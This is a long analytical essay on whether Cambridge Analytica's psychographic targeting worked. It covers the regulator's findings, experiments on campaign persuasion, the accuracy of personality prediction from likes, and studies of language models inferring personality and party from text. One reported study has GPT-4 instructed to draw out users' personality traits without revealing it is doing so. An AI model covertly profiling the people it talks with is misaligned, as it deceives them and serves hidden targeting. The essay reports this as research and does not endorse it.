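# What the Cambridge Analytica Case Teaches About the Risk of AI Persuasion

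## What Cambridge Analytica claimed and what investigators found

Cambridge Analytica was a political data firm known for its work on Republican campaigns in the United States between 2014 and 2016. It was a brand of the SCL group, a British business that also sold influence campaigns to governments and armed forces. Cambridge Analytica closed in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook data. The company said it could predict the personality of every American adult and send people political messages that suited their traits, a method called psychographic targeting. Many people came to believe that this had caused Donald Trump's election and Britain's departure from the European Union. Investigators who went through the company's files found mostly ordinary software and some inflated claims about data. Nobody has reliably measured how the messages affected voters.

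The case now comes up in arguments about language models, AI systems that can write messages and hold conversations. People can cite it as an early warning about automated persuasion, or as a warning about those who sell it. Which use is fair depends largely on what the company actually had and did.

### Clients, money and Facebook data

Robert Mercer, a hedge fund billionaire and Republican donor, founded Cambridge Analytica with a $15 million investment. His daughter Rebekah sat on its board with Steve Bannon, who later ran Trump's 2016 campaign, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Newly Published Cambridge Analytica Documents Show Unlawful Support for Trump in 2016*. The company's clients in the 2014 elections included the North Carolina Republican Party, the advocacy group For America, and former diplomat John Bolton's super PAC, according to Channel 4 News' *New documents reveal Cambridge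 Analytica pitched unique social media data*. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with a candidate. In the 2016 cycle, Ted Cruz's campaign paid the company roughly $5.8 million and Trump's paid nearly $6 million, according to federal records cited in News Sniffer's *Cambridge Analytica's US election work may violate law, legal complaint argues*.

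An impressive client list is weak evidence that the product worked, because some clients had another reason to buy. Mark Groombridge, a longtime adviser to Bolton, told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, that the company's data was "comically bad". He said Bolton's group spent more than $1.1 million on it anyway to keep the support of Mercer, who gave the group $5 million between 2014 and 2017. Groombridge left the group in 2015 and could have a grudge. But he showed the reporters an email from November 2014, long before the scandal, telling a colleague that the data had "serious credibility problems".

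The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. In June 2014 his firm, Global Science Research, signed a contract to sell data to SCL. About 300,000 people used Kogan's Facebook app, thisisyourdigitallife, which gave them a personality quiz and asked for access to their profiles. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data on a user's friends too, unless the friends had blocked this in their settings, so the app gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan compared the quiz answers with the pages users had "liked" to estimate the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz. His firm and SCL then matched people to American voter records by name, date of birth and location, which left about 30 million registered voters. Facebook had announced tighter rules in April 2014 and turned down Kogan's request for longer access, but it let the app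 keep running through a grace period.

Most of these details come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, which searched the company's offices in 2018. In its closing letter to Parliament, dated 2 October, the ICO (2020) said it had reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and over 300,000 documents.

### From data to votes

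Psychographic targeting works only if several steps all succeed, as the ads that Bolton's super PAC ran in 2014 for Thom Tillis, a Republican Senate candidate in North Carolina, illustrate. Cambridge Analytica first needed data about voters, which it had to use to predict each voter's score on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Then it had to decide which appeal suited which trait, so the ad for anxious people dwelt on terrorism while the ad for agreeable people talked about a safer world for children. Somebody had to write and film each version. The ads had to reach the right people and hold their attention. Finally, those people had to think or vote differently than they would have without the ads.

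The chain runs from data through prediction, tailoring, writing and reach to an effect on votes. If one step is weak, improving the others may do little good. Even perfect personality scores are useless if nobody writes ads to match them. In 2017, a sceptic in Machine Learning Times argued that writing could be the weak step, because the company was supposed to sort Americans into 32 personality categories and a campaign would have to develop, test and refine messages for each one. For Tillis, the company had one ad for each of the five traits.

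People who argue about the company often conflate whether it had less data than it claimed, whether its predictions were less accurate than it claimed, and whether its messages moved fewer voters than it claimed. Evidence on one of these questions helps fairly little in answering the others. For example, a firm could lie about the size of its database and still make good ads, or it could have a huge stolen database and make ads that don't persuade anyone.

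### The data and the predictions

Cambridge Analytica claimed in its marketing to have "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO concluded that this "may have been an exaggeration". The ICO had no complete list of the company's datasets, but it found evidence of what some of them contained in September 2015.

| Dataset | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
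| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Voter files from L2 and DataTrust | about 50 | 160 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Personality inventories | 10 | 30 million |

At most 30 million people could have appeared in every one of these files, and each of them would have had about 4,130 data points. Anyone outside the Facebook data had at most 3,550. Taken literally, the marketing claim implies 1.15 trillion data points in total, but the files in the table contain about 405 billion. The claim was exaggerated, but this was still an enormous amount of data, and some of it described people who had never agreed to share it.

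The count may matter less than the data's age and accuracy. BuzzFeed News' *The Truth About The Trump Data Team That People Are Freaking Out* reported that, according to two Republican operatives, the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, had pitched them on proprietary information that included Facebook data. One of them said it was too old to be helpful and that nobody could update it. The Trump campaign also had the Republican National Committee's voter file, which records decades of voting. *Cambridge Analytica, a Redux* (Rinehart, 2024) reports that the campaign tested the committee's data and found it far more accurate than the company's.

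In September 2016, Nix said the company had a model "to predict the personality of every single adult in the United States", as quoted in The Intercept's *Facebook Failed to Protect 30 Million Users From Having Their Data Harvested*. The ICO found that the company's data scientists mostly relied on free, widely used software libraries. They fed a dataset into many ready-made types of model and kept whichever predicted best, and the ICO saw no proprietary technology in this method.

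That finding undercuts claims of secret science, but it doesn't show that the predictions were bad, since competent data scientists everywhere use the same libraries. Sceptics may have made too much of it. The ICO's comment on accuracy is better evidence. The models had some success with people whose data had gone into building them, but the ICO wrote that accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower". This is a common problem in statistics, where a model picks up quirks of the people it learned from. The ICO gave no accuracy figure, and separate research addresses how well anyone can predict traits from likes. The ICO also found internal messages in which staff doubted the reliability of the work and worried about the gap between the company's public statements and what it was doing.

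The company also may not have used its psychological method for Trump at all. Nix said it had tested more than 175,000 ad variations, based on personality types, in a single day of the campaign. Gary Coby, who ran the campaign's digital advertising, called this a "100% Lie". BuzzFeed News interviewed 13 former employees, campaign staff and rival consultants, and their accounts suggested that the campaign never used the method. Two people at a conference after the election heard Matt Oczkowski, the company's head of product, say the same. The company's spokesman said it had not gone deeply into psychographics because it "simply did not have the time".

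However, the ICO suspected that someone had used at least part of the Kogan data in the 2016 presidential election, and it recovered evidence suggesting that the company had applied similar personality models to Republican National Committee data. Still, if the method played little or no part in Trump's campaign, his victory is no evidence that it works. The campaign's preference for other data also doesn't show that the method would have failed.

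### What the regulator left open

The ICO investigated how the company had processed personal data and whether somebody else could do it again. It did not try to measure persuasion. Some of the devices were damaged or encrypted, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. The regulator could not tell from the digital evidence whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data or, if so, which data.

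Critics thought the press read far too much into the letter. Ian Lucas, a former Labour MP, had sat on the parliamentary sub-committee that was expecting a full report from the regulator. In *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* (2020), he complained that Parliament got a letter of limited scope instead. He also thought the regulator had been too quick to believe AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that had built software for SCL and worked for several pro-Brexit campaigns. MPs raised this with Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, at a Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee hearing in January 2021 (*Online harms and the ethics of data*, 2021). Kevin Brennan MP cited new documents from Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica director, and findings by Canada's privacy commissioner. Both suggested closer ties between AggregateIQ and SCL than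 Denham had described. Denham answered that Kaiser's documents could be relevant, but that the letter and her office's three earlier reports were a sufficient account.

The critics have a point about the coverage. The regulator's letter does not support the headline of a short news summary by a communications institute, IIC's *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data*. The regulator criticised the company's poor data practices and wrote that they would probably have led to further action if the company had stayed in business. Its narrower conclusion was that the company had not been involved in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries, and that the data Kogan shared could not have been used there because it covered American voters. Lucas made the opposite error when he wrote that the regulator had confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Trump. The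 regulator had said only that it suspected this.

Most of these complaints concern Brexit and AggregateIQ. If the critics were right about all of them, the company would look worse legally, but we would know no more about whether its ads changed minds. *How the Cambridge Analytica scandal unravelled* (Clarke, 2020) recounts that MPs asked Christopher Wylie, the former employee who exposed the company, for evidence that its work had affected the referendum. He replied that an athlete who dopes loses the medal no matter how much the drug helped. That seems a fair argument about punishment, but it isn't evidence that the company's work affected the vote.

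### Did anyone test it?

Researchers usually test whether a message influences people by running a randomised experiment. They take a list of voters, randomly choose who will get the message, and later compare the two groups. Because the choice is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, and the average difference between them is the persuasive effect. Researchers report it in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If turnout is 50% in one group and 52% in the other, the effect is 2 percentage points. Someone selling the service could also report this as a 4% increase, because 2 is 4% of 50.

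Campaigns can run tests like this on a large scale, as Aggarwal et al. (2023) did with an entire $8.9 million digital advertising campaign. The closest thing from Cambridge Analytica is a set of case studies in its sales material, which leaked along with staff emails such as Murtfeld's *Slides & Youtube Videos* (2015).

The case study on Bolton's ads covers two groups of voters in North Carolina. The company reported a "34% uplift" in the share of anxious voters who named national security as their most important issue, and a 39% uplift among conscientious, agreeable voters. These look like relative increases. The company's charts run from 20% to 36% for the anxious group and from 12% to 20% for the other, so the gains can only have been about 7 to 9 percentage points for the first group and about 5 for the second. Quartz took the first result to mean 34% against 22%, a gap of 12 points,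 but the company's chart has the label "34% increase".

Effects of that size would still be impressive if they were real, but they cannot be checked. The company credited "independent testing" without naming the tester, and it did not give sample sizes or explain how the control group was chosen. Quartz noted that the leaked papers have no results for the other personality groups. Voters could also name national security as the top issue without voting for Tillis. Even a perfect version of this test would have compared people who saw the ads with people who did not, so it could not show whether matching ads to personality worked better than an ordinary ad about terrorism.

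The For America case study has a different problem because it compares people the company contacted with people it did not, without saying who decided which people to contact. The group wanted to turn out Republicans who had voted in 2010 or 2012 but not both, and the company reported an average increase in turnout of 8%, with "up to 23%" in one district in Washington State. The company's chart sorts people by how likely they were to vote beforehand, which helps somewhat. But if the online ads mostly reached people who were already following the election, those people would have voted at a higher rate anyway. The company also boasted that its most successful banner ads got clicks 0.33% of the time, against a North American average of 0.08% to 0.1%, but this compares its best ads with an average for all ads.

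After the 2016 election, Cambridge Analytica made further claims about its influence. According to the Campaign Legal Center, the company's February 2017 report linked its persuasion ads to a 3% average rise in Trump's favourability and said its turnout ads had produced a 2% increase in voters submitting absentee ballots. The company also argued that Trump would not have won Michigan without the last round of turnout videos it made for a pro-Trump super PAC. Trump won the state by fewer than 11,000 votes, a margin so small that nearly anyone who helped him could make the same argument without being able to check it.

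Neither the company nor anyone else appears to have published a controlled test of its effect on voters. Rokka (2018) remarked on how little evidence there was in *Cambridge Analytica's secret psychographic tool is a ghost from the past*, written in the weeks after the scandal broke. Mcneil (2018) reports in *Did Cambridge Analytica sway the election?* that the political scientist Eitan Hersh told a Senate committee in May 2018 that effective targeting from Facebook likes "strikes me as implausible". Another political scientist, Kevin Munger, told Clarke that many in his field had long regarded the company as "snake oil". These are informed judgements based on research into what campaigns normally achieve, not measurements of this company's work.

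The company had no demonstrated effect, but it may still have had one, because small effects are very hard to detect. If about half of a group normally votes, an experiment needs roughly 39,000 people who get the message and another 39,000 who don't for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point change in turnout. A change that small could decide a close election, and neither the regulator's files nor the company's brochures could confirm it or rule it out. The company might also have helped its clients in more ordinary ways. Some of the insiders who dismissed its executives' claims told BuzzFeed News that its data scientists on the Trump campaign did excellent work, for example in identifying a younger and more rural group of supporters.

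The missing evidence is some reason to doubt that the effect was large, because large effects are easy to demonstrate. By the same arithmetic, a test with about 400 people in each group would detect a change of 10 percentage points. The company had paying clients for several years and a strong commercial reason to show that its method worked. Yet one campaign staff member told BuzzFeed News that the company became "very hesitant" when staff wanted to test the psychographic method.

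## How much political campaigns persuade anyone

Political scientists have run hundreds of controlled experiments on political campaigns, while Cambridge Analytica seems never to have published one. Most of these experiments find that campaigns change very few votes in a general election and do somewhat better at getting people to vote at all. Without these findings, it is hard to judge either the company's claims or the newer results for language models.

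### Changing votes

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) provides the broadest evidence on vote choice. It combines 40 existing experiments with nine of Kalla and Broockman's own, covering mail, phone calls, doorstep canvassing, leaflets, television and online ads. In the existing experiments, contact in the last two months before a general election had an estimated average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.29 to 0.55 points, so campaigns persuaded at most about one voter in 175 and may have persuaded nobody.

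Many of the older canvassing experiments were small, so the two researchers ran more precise ones in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organisation. It invited voters to take online surveys on many topics, so that they would not connect the surveys with the canvassing. Canvassers then visited those voters with either a persuasive or a placebo script. Everyone in the comparison had opened the door, so any difference in later surveys came from the persuasive script. With these studies added, the average effect of personal contact close to a general election was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Poor canvassing is unlikely to explain the small effect, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor.

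Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on television and online ads, which matter more for judging Cambridge Analytica. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments on about 34,000 people. In most weeks from March to election day, a new national sample watched either campaign ads or a car insurance ad and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. The average ad moved people's view of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. These numbers probably overstate the effect of ads outside an experiment, since people at home can ignore an ad and have time to forget it. The experiments measured survey answers rather than votes, but Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found a small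 effect when they randomised ads and measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct.

The 2016 ads worked about equally well on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in swing states and elsewhere. This weakens the case for targeted messages, since targeting helps most when people respond very differently to the same ad. However, the researchers did not look at personality, so their result doesn't show whether psychographic targeting works.

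In the newest large experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users for the last six weeks before the 2020 election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and found no detectable effect on turnout or on what people thought of the candidates. A separate Facebook group lost only the ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data about people, a method fairly close to Cambridge Analytica's. That group voted for Trump slightly more often, but Allcott and colleagues thought this was probably chance, because the result was not significant once they allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested, and removing all political ads had no such effect. The study is a weaker test of persuasion than its size suggests, because 46% of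 the presidential ads on Facebook asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade.

### Getting people to vote

Turnout is easier to measure than vote choice, because American voter files record who voted. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, reanalysed 240 experiments and found that a doorstep conversation raised turnout by 3.05 percentage points in midterm and presidential elections and by 4.58 points in smaller ones. These figures cover only the people canvassers spoke to. Canvassers typically reach 25% to 30% of their list, so in a major election they raise turnout across the whole list by less than 1 point.

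Text messages do less per person but reach far more people. In the largest published experiment, researchers working with the nonprofit Vote.org randomised texts among about 7.1 million people before the 2018 midterms. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports that the texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. Mann and Haenschen estimated that Vote.org's texting in 2018 brought out 17,586 people who would not otherwise have voted. Texts that only encouraged early voting didn't raise turnout, because the same people just voted sooner.

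Aggarwal and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on an $8.9 million campaign, which tested the effect of months of advertising rather than a single ad. For eight months in 2020, a left-leaning group advertised against Trump in five swing states, and the average person in the treatment group got 754 ad impressions. Among the 2 million voters in the study, the ads changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. The researchers had no data on which candidate people voted for, so they could not tell whether the ads had changed anyone's mind.

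Nearly all of this evidence is American. One exception, *The mobilization of young voters*, tested 37,000 letters that a German party sent before the 2024 European Parliament election and found no detectable effect on turnout or vote share.

### Why the effects are small

Kalla and Broockman think party loyalty explains much of the pattern. A voter who knows which candidate is the Republican already has most of the information she will use. Fewer Americans than before hold views that pull them towards the other party, so learning more about a candidate's positions usually gives them another reason to vote as they already would have.

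By the last weeks of a campaign, voters have also heard the main arguments many times from the news and both parties, and have absorbed what they care to. The two sides' ads cancelling each other out can't explain the results of these experiments, because opponents don't know which voters are in the treatment group and can't aim their replies at them. A better objection is that an extra ad does nothing only because earlier ads did so much. Kalla and Broockman answer that most voters in their canvassing studies had no other persuasive visit at the door, and the visit still didn't change their votes. This seems right about canvassing, but it doesn't rule out that a candidate who stopped campaigning altogether would lose many votes.

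Some people never notice the message. This matters a lot for ads and texts, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the voters in the canvassing studies had talked with canvassers at the door.

When a message works, the effect may be gone by election day. Kalla and Broockman found four cases where researchers had contacted voters early and surveyed them more than once. Mailers in state legislative races raised support by 3 points at first but had no detectable effect later. Television ads for Texas governor Rick Perry raised his support by more than 5 points, but the gain disappeared within a week. Canvassing in the 2016 Ohio Senate race raised support by about 6 points in late August but had no measurable effect by election day. Surveying people right after they receive a message can therefore make a campaign look much more effective than it is.

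### Where campaigns do better

If voters decide mostly by party label, persuasion should be easier where the ballot has no labels or where every candidate belongs to the same party. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.23 points on ballot measures, where people vote on a proposed law. The average for primaries was 4.51 points, but the confidence interval ran from −1.40 to 10.42, so the estimate is very uncertain. Persuasion also seems easier when voters don't know the candidates. When canvassers in North Carolina handed out leaflets in 2016, the ones for a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race had a clear effect, while those for the governor's race did not.

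The experiments on 2016 ads don't fully fit this pattern. Ads shown during the primaries did no better than ads shown later, perhaps because most of the candidates were already famous.

Campaigns can also get better at choosing which voters to contact. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 race to learn who responded, then sent its canvassers to similar people. Kalla and Broockman estimated that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition. They had to use a weaker design than a randomised experiment for this estimate, and the approach worked only in some races.

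On this evidence, Cambridge Analytica's best chance to persuade people was probably its work for Ted Cruz in the Republican primaries. Cruz lost the nomination, but his loss is no better a test of the company than Trump's victory.

### The margins in 2016

Trump would have lost the presidency if Hillary Clinton had won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. A voter who switches takes one vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the number of switches needed is just over half the margin. The official results give these figures:

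| State | Votes cast | Trump's margin | Switches needed | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.80 million | 10,704 | 5,353 | 0.11% |
| Wisconsin | 2.98 million | 22,748 | 11,375 | 0.38% |
| Pennsylvania | 6.17 million | 44,292 | 22,147 | 0.36% |
| All three | 13.94 million | 77,744 | 38,875 | 0.28% |

At the average effect of 0.13 points, a campaign would have had to reach about 4.1 million voters to switch enough votes in Michigan. In Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, it would have had to reach more voters than there were. But at 0.55 points, the top of Kalla and Broockman's interval, reaching about 7 million people across the three states would have been enough. Coppock similarly said of his own results in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that small effects could decide a close election.

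The outcome therefore doesn't show whether the company had an effect. Many things could have swayed one voter in 360, including the candidates and the news in the final weeks.

### What the company would have had to achieve

Ordinary advertising could explain some of the results the company claimed. It linked its ads to a 3% rise in Trump's favourability. If this was a relative increase from, say, 40%, it was only 1.2 percentage points, and an ad could plausibly have that effect for a short time. The 2% increase in absentee voters might have come from people who would have voted anyway, as happened with Vote.org's early-voting texts.

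The company reported that John Bolton's ads raised concern about national security by roughly 5 to 9 points. That concern may be easier to change than a vote, especially if the company surveyed people soon after they saw the ads. To help Thom Tillis, the increase also had to last until election day and turn into votes, but the effects of ads in races with party labels usually do neither.

The turnout claims are harder to believe. The company reported that it increased turnout by an average of 8% for the group For America. If half of the people it targeted would have voted anyway, that is a gain of 4 percentage points, more than canvassers get from talking to people at the door in a major election. The increase of "up to 23%" in one district would be up to 11.5 points.

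The company also said its last round of turnout videos won Michigan for Trump. That would require the videos to have added at least 10,704 votes to his margin. If they raised turnout by 0.4 points, the effect Aggarwal and colleagues found among Biden leaners after eight months of ads, they would have had to reach almost 2.7 million likely Trump supporters. Only 2.28 million people in Michigan voted for him. Adding that many votes by canvassing would take about 350,000 successful doorstep conversations.

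To put Trump in the White House by changing people's minds, as many people believe it did, the company would have needed a still larger effect. If its messages reached a million voters in the three states, in the right proportions, they would have had to switch 3.9% of them, 30 times the average effect. With five million voters, they would have had to switch about 0.8%, six times the average. One mailing in Kalla and Broockman's collection had an effect of 3.9 points in a general election, but its organisers had first surveyed voters individually to find the persuadable ones, and most people don't answer such surveys. Cambridge Analytica claimed it could learn what would move people without asking them, by predicting their personalities from data.

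## Personal data and predicted personality

Cambridge Analytica could not survey 30 million Americans about their personalities, so it paid Aleksandr Kogan, the researcher who supplied its Facebook data, for a model that would predict them. The predictions were so inaccurate that most of any benefit from matching ads to personality would have been lost. Language models can make similar predictions without being trained specifically for the task, but they don't seem to predict personality much more accurately from ordinary text.

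### How the company scored voters

Kogan first needed people whose personalities and Facebook likes he could both observe. Kogan (2018), in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*, told a British parliamentary committee that the survey firm Qualtrics recruited 200,000 to 300,000 people in the summer of 2014. They earned three or four dollars each for filling in a survey and logging in to Facebook through his app. SCL paid the bill of about $800,000. The app recorded the name, birth date, location, gender and likes of each participant, and the same details for many of their friends. (Kogan says the app went by the name GSR App at the time, and that thisisyourdigitallife, the name the ICO uses, was a later version with only a few hundred users.)

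Kogan then had to predict personality traits from likes. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) describes the best-known published method, which used data from 58,466 volunteers. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 pages, and put a 1 wherever a person had liked a page. They then reduced the columns to 100 scores, each representing a pattern of pages that the same people tend to like. A regression found the weights on those scores that best reproduced the volunteers' questionnaire results. Kogan built his own variant, which also reduced likes to a smaller set of patterns. *How Cambridge Analytica's Facebook targeting model really worked*, published in The Conversation, quotes him describing it as "a multi-step co-occurrence approach".

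A trained model can score a person from a list of likes alone. Kogan ran the friends' likes through his model and delivered scores for 11 states in late 2014, then data for all 50 in early 2015. According to the ICO, the company matched this data to its voter files by name, birth date and location, then used the combined records to predict other characteristics, such as partisanship and interest in the National Rifle Association, and to find clusters of similar people for advertising.

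Every step introduces error. The questionnaire is a rough measure because people answer differently on different days. Likes are a limited record of a person, since the median volunteer in the 2013 study had 68. People who take surveys for a few dollars may also differ from their friends, which is one reason to take seriously the ICO's doubts about the predictions' accuracy for new people. A common name or a false birthday on Facebook can also link a score to the wrong voter.

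### How bad were the scores?

Kogan told his colleagues in an email, which The Outline published in March 2018 in *Read the full Kogan email*, that the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.3 for all five traits. A correlation (*r*) is 0 when two things have no linear relationship and 1 when their values fall exactly on a rising straight line. Coin flips would have a correlation of 0 with actual scores, though The Outline took 0.3 to mean that the model was hardly better than flipping a coin. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the model's chance of putting someone on the correct side of the midpoint is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, or about 60% at *r* = 0.3.

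Kogan made his scores sound much worse than this. He told Parliament that they were right about all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong about all five for about 6%. He didn't define "right", but the numbers fit a model that sorts people into low, medium and high on each trait. With a correlation of 0.3, such a model would choose the correct third about 42% of the time. If its errors on different traits were independent, it would get all five right for 1.3% of people and all five wrong for 6.6%, compared with 0.4% and 13% for random guessing. Getting all five traits right at once is hard, and an ad that appeals to one trait doesn't require it.

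He also said that the scores were less accurate than assuming everyone is average. This is true if accuracy is measured by average squared error. A model with a weak signal should place nearly everyone close to the average, but such scores look useless to a client, so Kogan spread them out to look more realistic. If the real trait has a variance of 1, calling everyone average gives an average squared error of 1. Cautious predictions would have an error of 1 − *r*², or 0.91, while predictions stretched to the same spread as the real trait have an error of 2(1 − *r*), or 1.4.

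Kogan concluded from this that using the scores for microtargeting "could realistically only hurt" a campaign. That doesn't follow, because stretching the scores doesn't change their order, and a campaign needs only the order to send one ad to the more anxious half of a list. As The Conversation pointed out, Kogan was also in the middle of a scandal and had a strong reason to play down what he had sold.

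His figure of 0.3 is still believable because it is close to what other researchers found. Kosinski and colleagues reported correlations of 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and no more than 0.30 for the other three traits. They tested the model on people whose data it had not learned from, though these people came from the same pool of volunteers. A meta-analysis cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found average correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for social media data, depending on the trait. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) reported the highest of these correlations, 0.56 for predictions from likes, compared with 0.49 for the judgements of people's Facebook friends. That study used a 100-question personality test, and a longer test usually gives a model less noisy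 scores to predict.

Likes reveal more about people's politics than about their personality. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the 2013 model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. This is easier than classifying people one at a time, so it doesn't mean the model classified 85% of people correctly. The Conversation's article argues that the company's personality scores partly measured demographics, since a model that finds people low in openness and high in neuroticism may simply be finding older, less educated Republican men. If so, the company paid for information it already largely had in its voter and consumer files.

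### What a wrong guess costs

The gain from matching ads to personality depends heavily on how accurately a campaign predicts personality. In a toy model, half of voters are anxious and half are calm, and the campaign has an ad for each type. A matching ad raises support by *m* percentage points, and a mismatched ad lowers it by *m*. If the campaign guesses a voter's type correctly with probability *p*, its expected gain is *pm* − (1 − *p*)*m* = (2*p* − 1)*m*.

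With *m* = 1 point, perfect guesses gain 1 point, guesses that are 60% accurate gain 0.2 points, and coin flips gain nothing. So at the accuracy Kogan reported, the company would have lost four-fifths of the benefit to wrong guesses.

This result depends on the assumption that a mismatched ad does harm. If it has no effect instead, choosing ads by coin flip would gain the campaign 0.5 points, choosing with 60% accuracy would gain 0.6 and choosing perfectly would gain 1, so Kogan's scores would add only 0.1 points over guessing. An *m* of 1 point is also generous, since Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact of any kind near a general election had an average effect of 0.13 points. If *m* were 0.13 and mismatched ads did harm, the scores would gain the campaign about one voter in 3,800.

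A campaign can improve its accuracy by contacting only the fifth of voters with the most extreme predicted scores. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be right about 71% of the time, and the gain per person contacted would rise to about 0.4 points. But because this leaves out four-fifths of voters, the total gain would be less than half what the campaign would get by contacting everyone.

The model also implies a limit on what better prediction can achieve. Raising accuracy from 60% to 100% multiplies the gain by five, which adds a lot if *m* is large and hardly anything if it is tiny. The model does not show whether matching a message to a known trait works at all.

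### Do language models guess better?

The claim that language models remove this bottleneck could mean that they predict personality more accurately or more cheaply. The evidence that they predict it more cheaply is much stronger.

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's models, could score people's personalities from their Facebook posts. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own questionnaire scores, about the same as Kogan's. The models had no training for the task, so a campaign using them with access to the posts could have skipped the $800,000 survey.

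*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could predict personality from conversations instead of old posts. In the study, 566 Americans each exchanged 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot, then took a 60-question personality test. When the chatbot acted as a helpful assistant, its later guesses about their personalities had an average correlation of only 0.117 with the test results. The correlation was 0.218 when it tried to get to know the person, and 0.443 when it was instructed to draw out the five traits without revealing that it was doing so.

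The table converts these correlations into the terms of the toy model, with *m* = 1 point and scores that follow a bell curve.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation | Correct side of the midpoint | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes, Kogan's model | 0.30 | 60% | 0.19 pp |
| Likes, best result above | 0.56 | 69% | 0.38 pp |
| Facebook posts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.29 | 59% | 0.19 pp |
| Chat with GPT-4 as an assistant | 0.117 | 54% | 0.07 pp |
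| Chat with GPT-4 getting acquainted | 0.218 | 57% | 0.14 pp |
| Chat with GPT-4 drawing out traits | 0.443 | 65% | 0.29 pp |

None of the language model results beats the best result from likes, which is more than a decade old. These studies used different people and questionnaires, so small differences between rows mean little.

Real chat histories are longer than 15 messages and may reveal more. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained RoBERTa, a small and fairly old language model, to sort them into three levels of each trait. It beat random guessing in several cases but not all. Its accuracy on extraversion was 44% above the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection, or about 48% if the baseline was one in three.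 In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reports a top accuracy of 61%, with better results for people with longer histories and poor results for conscientiousness.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* They gave three language models 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences, and concluded that the models' ability to infer personality was still limited. However, they compared the models' inferences with scores from a ten-question test, which is too short to measure personality precisely.

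Language models do better on politics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to guess whether people were Republicans or Democrats from what they had written on subjects other than politics. The test covered 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party and 1,992 Reddit users whose party the researchers judged from activity in partisan forums. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure that accounts for both missed members of a group and false alarms, and on which random guessing would score 0.5 here. GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit when it relied on the texts it was most confident about. Mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift could reveal a person's party, and arguments about religion were more revealing than talk about sport.

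On single texts, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the best conventional model, with 0.647 against 0.612 on Debate.org and 0.624 against 0.579 on Reddit. It gained more from combining many texts by the same person. But Lee and colleagues had to choose people who publicly stated their politics, and on Reddit they kept only those whose comments were well received by fellow partisans. Voters with weak or mixed loyalties are probably harder to classify, and they are the ones a campaign most wants to persuade. Cambridge Analytica already had predictions of party support for the voters in its files.

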